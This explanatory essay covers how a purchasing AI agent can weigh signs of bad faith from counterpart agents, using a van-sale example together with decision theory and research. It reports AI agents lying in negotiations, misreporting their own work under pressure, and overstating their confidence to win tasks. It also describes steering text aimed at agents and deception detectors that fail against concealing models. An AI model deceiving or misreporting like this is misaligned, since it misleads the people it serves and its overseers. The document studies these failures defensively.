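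A single accuracy score can hide such differences. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call a software tool. Google's gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) argues that common measures of calibration similarly mix a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with its general tendency to sound confident.

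The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters when fixing an over-suspicious agent. Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion of several models by altering their internal activations, then trained four models to behave like their own altered versions. The training moved the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready to act. If the same is true of wariness, a developer could make an agent less suspicious without making it worse at telling trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones. But when Cacioli varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, sensitivity and criterion changed together.

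Chu and Huang found a related problem in how models respond to evidence. In one task, the best choice was to keep the basic contract after a partner's success and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. Both models adjusted in the right direction but chose too much protection each time.

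More accurate beliefs did not reliably prevent errors. When Chu and Huang supplied the exact probabilities in 24 of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 tasks, so the tasks are not beyond current models. But they are easier than negotiating with a stranger who may be lying, because the partners in most of them were merely unreliable and the rules were stated in full.

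### When false alarms are worth their cost

At the 5% threshold, 19 of every 20 inspections find nothing wrong, but all 20 together cost $6,000, the same as one failing unit. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains panic attacks and other apparently excessive bodily defences in the same way. An animal that hears a noise should flee if the probability of a lion exceeds the energy used in fleeing divided by the harm from staying when a lion is there. If fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to 10,000, the threshold is 1%, and 99% of flights at that threshold will be false alarms. The same formula gives the 5% threshold for the van inspection, which is $300 divided by $6,000.

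Haselton and Buss (2000) apply this reasoning to human judgment in *Error Management Theory*. They argue that evolution favoured biases toward whichever error was less harmful, even if people then made more errors in total. A false alarm can be the more harmful error. Scientists, for example, usually regard a false discovery as worse than a missed one, and set their statistical tests accordingly.

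The argument justifies many false alarms only when the response does little harm compared with the danger. An inspection is cheap, but walking away costs the caterer $3,000 whenever the seller was honest. At the one-third threshold for walking away, two of every three abandoned deals would have been good. At the threshold for inspecting, 19 inspections would find nothing wrong for each one that found a problem. The risk of a failing unit therefore justifies inspecting far more often than walking away.

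Unequal losses also give the agent no reason to change what it believes. McKay and Efferson point out that such losses justify a bias in behaviour, but the most useful belief is normally still the one that best fits the evidence. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) illustrates this with a gamble that pays $10,000 with a probability of 1% and otherwise costs one dollar. A sensible person accepts the gamble while expecting to lose the dollar.

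An agent that exaggerates a danger to be careful counts the possible loss twice, once in its estimate of the risk and again in its threshold for acting. Suppose the caterer's agent inflates its estimate from 7.5% to 45%. It will order the inspection, which it should have done at 7.5% anyway. But if no inspector is free, it will also turn down a deal worth $2,320 on average, and it will mislead the caterer about the seller. An agent should keep its estimates calibrated so that they work for every decision, since an exaggeration that suits one precaution will usually be wrong for the next.

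McKay and Efferson allow an exception when something prevents accurate beliefs, because a distorted belief may then help if it happens to produce the right behaviour. A developer whose model estimates probabilities badly might reasonably tell it to inspect every van above a certain price. This instruction is better written as a rule about inspections than as a claim that most sellers cheat.

Better evidence reduces both kinds of error. Nesse notes that when signals of danger and safety are easier to tell apart, false alarms can fall without loss of protection. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, a mathematical study of how animals come to use cues, finds that the best bias depends on the difference between the harms done by the two errors, while investment in telling the cases apart depends on their sum. This suggests that if a lost deal and a bad purchase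 are both expensive, the agent should put more effort into finding out whether the deal is good, instead of just becoming more or less cautious.

### When the base rate is unknown

One objection is that nobody knows the base rate this calculation starts with. It might be 2% in one marketplace and far higher in another, and figures for human sellers may not apply to agents.

A rough range for the base rate is often enough. Suppose the seller can neither name the garage nor produce an invoice, and the two signs are independent, with a combined likelihood ratio of 40. An inspection is then the best choice for the caterer's agent at any base rate from about 0.13% to 18%. If no inspection is available, the exact base rate matters more. At 2%, the agent should walk away, but at 1% the probability of a failing unit is only 29% and it should buy. Cheap checks are therefore especially valuable in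 new markets, where base rates are least certain.

Another option is to set the threshold by how many honest counterparts it would flag. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, do this for simulated payments by AI agents, generated from data on real services. They allowed their fraud detectors to flag up to 10% of honest sessions and fitted the thresholds to honest traffic alone, so they didn't need to estimate how common fraud is. On new data, the detectors flagged 6.5% of honest sessions. But this method limits only the harm from false alarms, and whether the fraud it catches justifies that harm still depends on how common fraud is.

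An agent can also learn the base rate from its own dealings, although it will not see how the counterparts it rejected would have behaved. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an organisation that audits a random share of claims and penalises false ones. Even when the mix of claimants is unknown and changes from round to round, their learning method does about as well over time as the best fixed audit policy. The result requires many rounds, so it would help a marketplace or a busy buying service more than a caterer who needs one van.

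### When cheats adapt

The likelihood ratios can change as dishonest sellers adapt. If they learn that buyers' agents ask for an invoice, they will forge one. Once 95% of them can produce an invoice, the same share as honest sellers, a missing invoice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt and colleagues, models this as a game in which a jury announces a rule and a contestant then alters their features to pass. Hardt and colleagues connect it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to manipulate it.

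Keeping the rule for distrust secret offers limited protection. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) observes that people who cannot see a rule try to work it out and game it. A cheat could send one buyer's agent a hundred slightly different listings and note which it accepts.

Evidence that is hard or impossible to fake is more useful. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) compares rules based on the causes of an outcome with rules based on features that merely accompany it. People who change a cause may improve the outcome, while those who change an accompanying feature only deceive the judge. A polite tone or a tidy invoice merely accompanies a sound van. To pass a competent inspection, the seller has to repair the compressor, which gives the caterer a sound van.

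A counterpart can also exploit a fixed threshold by keeping each fraud just below it. In tests by Srivastava and Paul, some sellers overcharged by 15% to 70%. Honest prices moved too, and the detectors tolerated up to 1.45 times the quoted price. The detectors flagged only 3% of the overcharging sessions, which is no better than chance. Srivastava and Paul report that a stricter limit would have caught more but refused about a fifth of honest traffic.

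For very small payments, no level of suspicion can justify a human check. In one dataset, the median payment was $0.007, and one human review cost 143 times as much. Losing that payment to fraud would cost less than reviewing it, but a seller could repeat the fraud thousands of times. An agent should therefore also judge the total at risk from each counterpart over time. Detectors that used each counterpart's history caught 53% of the sessions in which someone had split a payment to stay under a limit, but none of those in which the money went to a different recipient each time.

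Random checks below the threshold are another defence. A cheat who has learned the caterer's rule can name a garage and forge an invoice. The agent then calculates a probability of only about 0.7%, well below the base rate, and buys unseen. If 0.7% is still correct, this does little harm, because the average loss of about $42 is far less than the price of an inspection. But easy success may attract more cheats until the true figure is far higher. Inspecting one such van in ten would cost an average of $30 per van and give a large buyer early warning of the increase.

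Random checks can also deter fraud if someone can punish those who are caught. In the model by Das and colleagues, cheating becomes unprofitable once the audit probability exceeds the gain from a false claim divided by the penalty. A marketplace that fined sellers ten times their gain would need to audit just over a tenth of suspicious listings. The caterer, acting alone, can only refuse to buy, so a seller it catches cheating can still try the next customer.

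Counterparts may also adapt what they say about their own reliability. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. The user delegates only if success seems likely enough, so the agent has a reason to report enough confidence to get the task. They prove that honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in their two-round game. If the user assumed honesty, they would attribute a failure to bad luck, and the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation. In their experiment, a language model in the agent's role claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail.

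A good record can be part of such a strategy too. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows that it is beneficial to build credibility through reliable behaviour and, in some situations, to exploit that reputation later. A seller's agent might complete fifty honest sales of kitchen equipment before it offers a van with a failing unit. Those sales are evidence of honesty, but mostly in deals where cheating would have gained little. The threshold for a check should also fall as the possible loss grows. If the caterer stood to lose $60,000 instead of $6,000, a $300 inspection would be worthwhile at a 0.5% probability of that loss.

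## Signs of bad faith, and how they differ from hard bargaining

How much a sign counts depends largely on how often honest counterparts show it. Nearly every cheat asks for a good price, but so does nearly every honest seller, so the caterer's agent learns almost nothing from the asking price. Few cheats would ask a buyer's agent to hide something from the buyer, but a cheat is still much more likely to ask than an honest seller, who has even less reason to. A single request of this sort should therefore raise serious doubts.

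Nobody has measured how often each sign appears in markets where agents trade, so a ranking of the signs has to be based on related experiments and on how easily an honest counterpart could show each one.

| Strength | Sign | How an honest counterpart might come to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | High opening price | It leaves itself room to come down |
| Weak | Silence about its limit | Revealing the limit would cost its principal money |
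| Weak | Threat to leave | It has other options, or wants a concession |
| Ambiguous | Sudden deadline | Its principal's plans have changed |
| Ambiguous | Rival bidder nobody can check | Someone else really has made an offer |
| Ambiguous | Flattery | Its model writes warmly to everyone |
| Ambiguous | Change of story | It is correcting an error |
| Strong | False claim about something important | Its principal or its model made a mistake |
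| Strong | Reopening agreed terms | New facts emerged, or it had no authority to agree |
| Strong | Refusing a reasonable check | The check is harder to arrange than it looks |
| Strong | Asking the agent to keep something from its own principal | Hardly ever happens |
| Strong | Claiming to speak for the agent's principal | The two principals have talked directly |
| Strong | Text written to steer the agent | Clumsy formatting requests can look similar |

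### Hard bargaining

A seller's agent can bargain hard by opening high, keeping its limit private or threatening to leave, all without misdescribing the van. If it had opened at $27,000, the caterer's agent would have learned nothing about the compressor. An unusually low price would be a better reason to ask questions, because a seller who knows the compressor is failing may want to sell before anyone inspects it.

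A threat to leave may be a bluff. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compared what agents wrote with their private reasoning. Across buyers and sellers, agents claimed a nonexistent constraint in 9.4% of turns and called an offer final while planning to continue in 0.7%. Bluffs like these misstate what the speaker will accept but don't change what the goods are worth.

An agent's silence is normal bargaining only when it concerns the agent's own position. Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out Loud*, simulated the sale of a 2016 Nissan Altima with an early transmission fault that could cost about $6,000 to repair within six months. They told the seller's agent about the fault and instructed it not to reveal it. The buyer's agent knew the mileage, the asking price and a market valuation. The car's price of $12,600 was only $60 above the top of the valuation range, so nothing about the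 price suggested a fault. An agent that will not name its lowest price is protecting its principal's share of the surplus, but when an agent dodges a direct question about a fault, the sale may produce no surplus at all.

### Signs with two readings

Honest sellers have deadlines too. The van's owner may be moving abroad, or may have to clear a parking space by the weekend. But a cheat sets a deadline to stop the buyer from checking, so an offer that ends tonight, which probably leaves no time for an inspection, is more suspicious than one that ends on Friday and does leave time.

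A seller can easily invent a rival bidder, and the buyer can rarely find out whether the rival exists, but some rivals are real. In Project Deal, an Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby for $60, and Anthropic reports that several interested buyers bid it up to $65. That agent could have truthfully told one buyer about the others.

Flattery and emotional appeals are hard to interpret because a model's manner often comes from its instructions. The agent that haggled over the folding bike like an unlucky cowboy claimed to have little money and holes in its boots. Its principal had only asked for a dramatic style, though the claims look like an attempt to exploit pity. Warmth is more worrying when it replaces an answer, for example if the caterer's agent asks about the compressor and the other agent only compliments the caterer's business.

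A change of story can be a sign of honesty. If the seller's agent says a garage serviced the unit in May, then corrects this to January without prompting, it weakens its own case. A date that changes only after the garage has contradicted it is more troubling. Small inconsistencies are also common in true accounts. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, a 2025 study of deception in text, language models often cited contradictions or logical gaps when they mistook honest texts for deceptive ones. A conflict between the story and an established fact therefore deserves more weight than a conflict within the story.

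### Signs that honest counterparts seldom show

A claim is *material* if the truth would change whether a careful buyer would deal, or on what terms. The state of the van's cooling unit is material, but the name of its previous owner usually is not. A false material claim is a strong sign of bad faith because an honest seller has every opportunity to get it right and knows the buyer will rely on it. Mistakes still happen, though, and AI agents may make them often.

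Reopening agreed terms is a strong sign of bad faith when nothing has changed except the other side's bargaining position. Suppose the two agents settle on $21,000, the caterer hires a driver to collect the van, and the seller's agent then asks for $22,000. The caterer would lose the driver's fee by refusing, and a cheat may have counted on that. An honest agent might reopen the deal because it has discovered a fault, because its principal never authorised the price, or because the two sides understood the terms differently. In the negotiations Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran for *PieArena*, either side could report at the end that the written terms did not match its understanding, and the researchers did not count such a mismatch as a lie.

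A check is reasonable if it concerns something material, takes little of the other side's time or money, and is normal for a purchase of that size. An honest seller may still refuse a particular check, perhaps because the van is in another city or because they are tired of buyers who miss appointments. But a seller with a sound van usually has a way to prove it and a reason to do so. Refusing every inspection, regardless of who pays or when it happens, is therefore much harder to explain than refusing one tomorrow morning.

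If the seller's agent asks the caterer's agent to keep something from the caterer, that is a sign of bad faith. The caterer's agent works for the caterer, and an honest seller rarely gains anything from the caterer's ignorance. A seller may, however, legitimately ask the caterer's side not to publish an address or pass a price on to other buyers.

The seller's agent may also claim to speak for the caterer, for example by writing that the caterer has already approved payment. This could be true if the caterer and the seller have talked on the phone. But a buyer's instructions coming through the seller is strange, and the caterer's agent can ask the caterer. If the caterer never approved anything, the seller's agent has made a false claim about something the caterer's agent is better placed to know.

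Persuasion offers reasons that a human buyer could also weigh, such as low mileage or a new compressor, whereas text written to steer an agent works only if the reader is a model that follows whatever it reads. Such text may address the agent as software, be disguised as a notice from the marketplace or the agent's developer, or dictate what the agent should conclude. The caterer's agent can check whether the passage would make sense in a letter to the caterer. A request to reply in a certain format would fail that test but does no harm, so what the text is meant to make the agent do also matters. Because an outsider may have taken over the seller's agent, steering text is better evidence that the messages are dangerous than that the seller is dishonest.

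A cheat who knows these signs will avoid the strong ones, so the caterer's agent should not trust a seller much more for showing none of them.

### What capable agents misstate

False statements are common in negotiations between AI agents, even when nobody is selling faulty goods. Zhu and colleagues adapted scenarios from business-school courses, including job offers, a licence and a price quote for a service. They collected more than 25,000 transcripts and compared 13 models. A separate model checked the agents' statements against the instructions each side had received. It counted as lies any invented facts, approvals or policies, and any false statements about the speaker's own limits or the rules of the deal. It did not count opinions or vague remarks such as "budget is tight".

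By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 about 34 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32, compared with 16 for Grok 3 and 11 for Grok 4. Newer models have since replaced all of these. When only the price was open, rather than several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from about 23 to about 50, and the rate for o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, rose from 6 to 47. Zhu and colleagues suggest that talk about price relies more on claims the other side cannot check, such as costs and outside quotes.

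Many of the lies resemble what a human negotiator might say. In one job negotiation, Gemini 3 Pro played the recruiter and claimed that company policy reserved a certain amount of holiday for vice presidents. Its instructions listed that amount as negotiable and included no such policy. In a licensing negotiation, another agent called $15 million its absolute cap, although its instructions set no cap. The judge treated anything missing from the instructions as an invention, which seems fair for a policy used as leverage but might be too strict for a harmless detail.

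An agent that knowingly invents a policy intends to deceive, and to that extent it is acting in bad faith. But if capable agents do this in ordinary job negotiations, an invented limit or policy is weak evidence that the seller is also lying about the van. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also found that better-informed agents mislead their counterparts. The caterer's agent should expect false claims about limits and give them little weight, but it should be more suspicious when the false claims are about the goods, the payment or the agreement.

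Even a routine bluff, if believed, can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation in which a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had costs of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the goods at 26.6. All of the buyer's offers would have given the seller a profit, but the seller claimed they wouldn't, and the buyer repeated the false claim in its own explanation. The seller then rejected 26, which would have left it with a gain of 3.6 and the buyer with 0.6, and they made no deal.

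### Error and deceit

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition in which a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. The caterer's agent therefore has to work out both whether a doubtful claim is false and whether the other side knew it was. Evidence that the claim is false may be of little help in deciding whether the other side knew.

A false statement is not always a sign of bad faith. One agent in Project Deal blamed its late reply on moving house. The excuse was plainly false, but models often produce such false details, called *confabulations*, without any apparent plan to deceive. Anthropic notes in its report that confabulations illustrate the risks of running such a market outside an experiment without further safeguards. If an agent had made up a service date for a cooling unit in the same way, the buyer could have lost thousands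 of dollars even though the seller had not lied.

Suppose the seller's agent names a garage, and the garage says it has never seen the van. The service claim is now almost worthless, whatever the explanation. How strongly this suggests bad faith depends on how often honest sellers' agents make the same error. If 20% of bad-faith sellers' agents and 1% of honest sellers' agents make such a false claim, the likelihood ratio is 20, and the probability of bad faith rises from the 2% base rate to 29%. If agents confabulate so often that 5% of honest sellers' agents do it, the ratio is only 4, and the probability rises to 7.5%.

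Even at 7.5%, the van is still a risky purchase. An honest seller's cooling unit can also fail, especially if no garage has serviced it, so the chance of a failing unit is now higher than the chance of bad faith. The caterer's agent should also doubt other details from the seller's agent, such as the mileage.

Researchers can separate error from deceit more easily than a buyer can, because they control what the agent knows. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with clear facts and looked for reports that contradicted those facts. For example, an agent might claim to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file did not exist. Each of the 1,532 tasks had a neutral version and one that added pressure, a reward, weak oversight or conflicting goals.

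The added conditions made all nine models more deceptive in every type of task. When the agents had to use tools and report the results, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception rose from 2% to 37%, and Claude Opus 5's from 9% to 36%. On long tasks, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3% to almost 100%. These tasks were not negotiations, and the agents were mostly misreporting their own work, but a seller's agent could do the same in the van sale. If it cannot open the garage's invoice, it might tell everyone, including the seller, that it has read it. The caterer's agent also cannot see how hard the seller is pressing for a quick sale, so an agent's honesty in an easy deal is weak evidence that it will be honest under pressure.

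A pattern of false statements is better evidence of bad faith than a single one, because honest errors should sometimes favour the other side. In one of the salary negotiations run by Zhu and colleagues, Grok 4 complained that an offer of $144,000 was $21,000 below the market midpoint it had researched. Its instructions put the midpoint at about $150,000, so the real gap was about $6,000. The judge recorded a lie, but a slip in arithmetic would look the same from outside. The caterer's agent would have more reason to suspect bad faith if the seller's agent made several errors that all favoured the seller, or repeated a claim after seeing proof that it was false.

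### Why manner is a poor guide

People detect lies only slightly better than chance. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so they mistook 39% of truths for lies. A judgment that someone is lying therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If the caterer's agent judged sellers this way, an impression of dishonesty would raise its estimate from 2% to 2.4%.

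Liars are hard to detect partly because they behave so much like honest people. *I Told You So!*, a study of people's beliefs about lying, cites an earlier review of 158 possible cues to deception, such as avoiding eye contact. Nearly three quarters of the cues had no relation to lying, and most of the others had only a weak one. What people say is somewhat more useful than how they behave, because liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more often.

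People also mistake awkwardness for dishonesty. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011), which combined studies of the impressions behind such judgments, found that judging someone deceptive correlated strongly (0.59) with an impression of incompetence. An agent that judged counterparts this way would distrust an honest but badly built agent that loses its place, and believe a fluent one that presents a forged invoice.

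According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's *truth-default theory*, people normally assume that others are honest, without even considering the alternative, until something triggers suspicion. Levine regards this default as useful, because communication would break down without it and most people are honest most of the time. In an experiment he published with Steven McCornack in 1990, even participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious tended to believe what they heard.

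In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (2022), Levine separates what people say from their specific behaviours and the overall impression they make, and advises interviewers to ignore the last two. However, four of the five most informative indicators in the earlier review were overall impressions, such as seeming nervous or uncertain. Levine objects that these lead to predictable errors because many honest people seem dishonest. An honest autistic person, for instance, may come across as deceptive. Levine himself has no visual memory, so he could not give a visually detailed account of something he had really seen.

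Social Science Space's *putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) reports Levine's estimate that useful background knowledge can raise lie-detection accuracy to as much as 75%. In one study, students who were near chance on unfamiliar topics reached 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus. When Levine and colleagues asked people to recall a lie they had caught, most described evidence or a confession. Levine therefore recommends that interviewers investigate before the interview and choose questions whose answers they can check.

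Whether a claim is plausible also depends on context. One agent in Project Deal offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and explained that the employee it represented had let it buy a gift for itself. A wary seller could easily have taken this for a trick, but the employee had given that instruction. Similarly, a claim that a van's cooling unit needed three services in a year might sound like a lie to a general-purpose model but normal to a refrigeration mechanic.

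An agent that reads only text can't misread eye contact or fidgeting, but it can still misread tone. Tone may be even less informative in agents than in people, since a developer can make any agent sound calm, warm or hesitant by changing its instructions. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a comment on other researchers' experiments, Levine argues that suspicion is still useful where deception is common or especially harmful, but that trust works better where honesty is common and deception does little harm.

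### Models as lie detectors

Computers detect human lies in text better than unaided people do, but not well enough to rely on. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of research and combined the results of 3,653 classification models, which averaged 74.4% accuracy when half the statements were lies. Large language models did slightly worse than simpler statistical methods, perhaps because researchers mostly used them without training them for the task.

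If a detector with this accuracy were equally good at recognising lies and truths, its warning would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. That would raise the probability of bad faith from 2% to 5.6%, barely enough to justify a $300 inspection. In the earlier van example, failure to name the garage that serviced the unit was stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4.

Detecting lies in a real market would probably be harder. Fewer than a quarter of the models that Loconte and colleagues reviewed had been tested on data from an independent source, and their accuracy on that data was almost five percentage points lower on average. Some earlier detectors did no better than chance when they moved from one type of lie to another. The detectors also made poor use of base rates. When 90% of the statements were of the same kind, the predicted accuracy was 83.6%, although always guessing that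 kind would have been right 90% of the time.

Instructions can make a model more suspicious without making it better at detecting lies. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 with different theories of lying. Truth-default theory generally made the models call more messages truthful, whether or not they were. A method that looks for checkable details made them more likely to call messages deceptive in four of five datasets. Accuracy also varied greatly with the material. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* offers a possible explanation in its finding that language models judge honesty by factual accuracy. The models struggled with opinions and personal experiences, where they had no facts to check, and often cited an honest tone or a coherent story when they missed a deception.

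Language models find lies told by other models no easier to detect. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play 100 games of Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to identify a hidden minority of killers. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. The paper reports that the players were 52% accurate overall, although the counts it lists give about 57%. Speakers had labelled roughly 72% of the judged statements in those counts deceptive, so calling every statement deceptive would have been more accurate.

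Honest roles also attracted suspicion. The Doctor, who secretly protects other players, received an average suspicion score of 61%, compared with 53% for the killers. On average, 51% of observers flagged statements that the speaker considered honest, but only 40% flagged fabrications. Observers improved slightly over the rounds, as their suspicion of the killers rose from 52% to 62% while their suspicion of ordinary players stayed roughly flat. Speakers labeled their own statements and may have done so wrongly, and a game in which everyone has secrets differs from a sale. Still, the results suggest that models can mistake withholding information for deceit. That would be a serious fault in bargaining, where every competent agent keeps its limit private.

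Even access to a model's inner workings does not reliably reveal deception. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four detectors. Two read the model's internal activity, one used the probabilities of its answers to follow-up questions, and one read its written reasoning. On models instructed to lie, the first three typically reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on lies and on truths) of 0.81 to 0.85. On models trained to conceal something, they fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The detector that read written reasoning reached 0.82 on these models, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their hidden beliefs.

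Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. The caterer's agent has even less information, because it sees only the messages that the seller's agent chooses to send. It should treat any impression that those messages are dishonest as weak evidence, and use it mainly to decide what to ask next.

### The van seller's three statements

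The seller's agent has mentioned a recent service, another buyer and a deadline tonight. Only the service concerns the van itself. That claim is material and easy to check, but until someone checks it, it is neither a good nor a bad sign. Even if true, it could mislead, since a garage may have serviced the unit and advised the owner to replace it. It is better to ask what the garage found than whether the unit was serviced.

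The other buyer and the deadline are both ambiguous signs. A seller with a second enquiry has a reason to want an answer tonight, so the caterer's agent should not count them as two warnings. The deadline is more worrying because it may rule out an inspection.

Suppose 30% of bad-faith sellers and 20% of honest ones send a message like this. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the message raises the probability of bad faith from 2% to 3%. That is below the 5% at which a $300 inspection starts to pay for itself, and far too low for an accusation. If the seller's agent then cannot name the garage, the probability rises to about 11%, instead of the 7.5% calculated without the message, and inspecting is the best choice in both cases.

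The caterer's agent will probably learn more by asking for more time than it did from the original message. If the seller's agent agrees to hold the van until noon tomorrow, the deadline was only pressure, and the inspection can go ahead. If it refuses ever to allow an inspection, as 40% of bad-faith sellers and 2% of honest ones might, the probability of bad faith rises from 3% to 38%, even if the garage question is still unanswered. That is above the one-third threshold for buying unseen, and with no inspection available, the caterer's agent should walk away.

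## Checking what the counterpart says

An honest seller and a cheat can send the same reassuring message, so the caterer's agent needs something that an honest seller can provide more easily than a cheat can, such as a record from the garage, an inspection or a promise that is expensive to break.

### What talk alone can convey

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who has private information and a receiver whose decision affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. The receiver learns more when the two parties' preferences are more similar.

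Suppose a mechanic scores the cooling unit from 0 to 100. Every score is equally likely, and the harm from a wrong estimate grows with the square of the error. The mechanic, a friend of the seller, wants the caterer to believe the score is 5 points higher than it is. If the caterer took exact scores at face value, the mechanic would add 5 to each, and the caterer would learn to subtract 5. The caterer therefore can't trust exact scores but can still trust broad grades. When the score is on the border between two grades, the mechanic must have no preference between them, which makes each grade 20 points wider than the one below it. The most informative grades are 0–13, 13–47 and 47–100.

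If the mechanic wants to exaggerate by 10 points, only two grades remain, 0–30 and 30–100. If the mechanic wants to exaggerate by 25 or more, the caterer learns nothing. The lowest grade is always the narrowest, so bad news from someone who wants to exaggerate is more precise than good news.

The seller has a stronger motive to mislead than the mechanic, because a seller wants a high price whatever the condition of the unit. If nobody could check the service claim and a lie had no consequences, the claim would carry no information. Some real sellers dislike lying and others fear being caught, but the caterer's agent should still give an unsupported claim little weight. It can put more trust in statements that both sides want to be accurate. For example, the seller's agent has good reason to give the correct address of the yard where the van is parked, because both sides lose if the driver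 goes to the wrong place.

### When silence is informative

Buyers can learn more when sellers can prove what they say. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller who can be vague or silent but cannot lie, because anyone can check the facts for free after the sale. The buyer sees a box that could hold up to 100 apples and knows the seller has counted them. If the seller promises at least six on the label, the buyer should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer should assume that a box with no label is empty.

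The same reasoning works for vans. Suppose equal numbers of vans are worth $24,000, $20,000 and $15,000, every seller can prove their van's value for free, and buyers pay what they expect a van to be worth. If no seller offered proof, buyers would pay the average of about $19,700. Sellers of the best vans would therefore show their proof and get $24,000. The average value of the remaining vans would then be $17,500, so sellers of the $20,000 vans would show their proof too. Buyers would then know that any van without proof was worth $15,000. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

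An agent should be just as cautious about selective proof. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) describes a salesman whose chart lists one furnace as having lower lifetime costs than some of the models a customer has considered. The chart may be accurate, but the customer should ask about the models it leaves out.

Unraveling can fail when an honest seller may have nothing to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information whose release would not harm the firm's earnings. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, explain the idea that later models took from this work: nobody can prove that they lack information, so someone with bad news can pretend to have no news.

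For example, suppose 10 of every 100 vans have a failing unit, and a fifth of all sellers have no test report. Of the 90 sellers with sound vans, 18 have no report to show. The 10 sellers with failing units also show nothing, whether or not they have a report. Ten of the 28 silent sellers therefore have a failing unit, so silence raises the probability of a failing unit from 10% to 36%. In Grossman's model, silence would raise it to 100%.

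Bertomeu and colleagues treat every obstacle to disclosure as a cost that only the sender knows, and that is infinite if the proof does not exist. They find that senders disclose more as these costs fall. The caterer's agent can therefore remove innocent reasons for silence, for example by offering to pay for a test at a time the seller chooses. If 16 of the 18 honest sellers accept and all ten of the others refuse, ten of the 12 sellers who are still silent (83%) have a failing unit.

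People often give too little weight to the fact that someone has withheld information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information, at least until they had received repeated feedback.

An agent can also be too suspicious of a counterpart that doesn't explain itself. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, had one GPT-4.1 agent propose financial trades and another approve or reject them. The borderline trades all complied with the rules, but the approving side had a built-in policy of rejecting unclear proposals that came without checkable claims. It approved between 0% and 9% of the borderline trades when the proposing agent sent only the trade, and over 96% when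 that agent added a few structured claims, such as the purpose of the trade and whether the risk was within limits. An agent that always assumes the worst can therefore reject many good deals, and giving the counterpart a simple form to fill in may prevent this.

### What a check is worth

If the agent would otherwise rely on a claim, the value of checking it is:

value = probability that the claim is false × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided − cost of the check

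With a perfect inspection, this gives the 5% threshold calculated earlier. A more realistic inspection might miss a fifth of failing units, perhaps because some break down only after hours of work on a hot day. It would then prevent an average loss of 0.8 × $6,000 = $4,800 per failing unit, so at a price of $300 it would pay for itself when the chance of failure is above 6.25%.

An imperfect inspection can still make a doubtful deal worth taking. If each van has a 45% chance of a failing unit, 55 of every 100 vans are sound and earn the caterer $165,000 in total. Nine of the 45 failing vans pass the inspection and cost the caterer $54,000, and inspecting all 100 vans costs $30,000. That leaves a profit of about $810 per van, compared with $1,350 if the inspection never erred and a loss of $1,050 if the caterer bought without inspecting.

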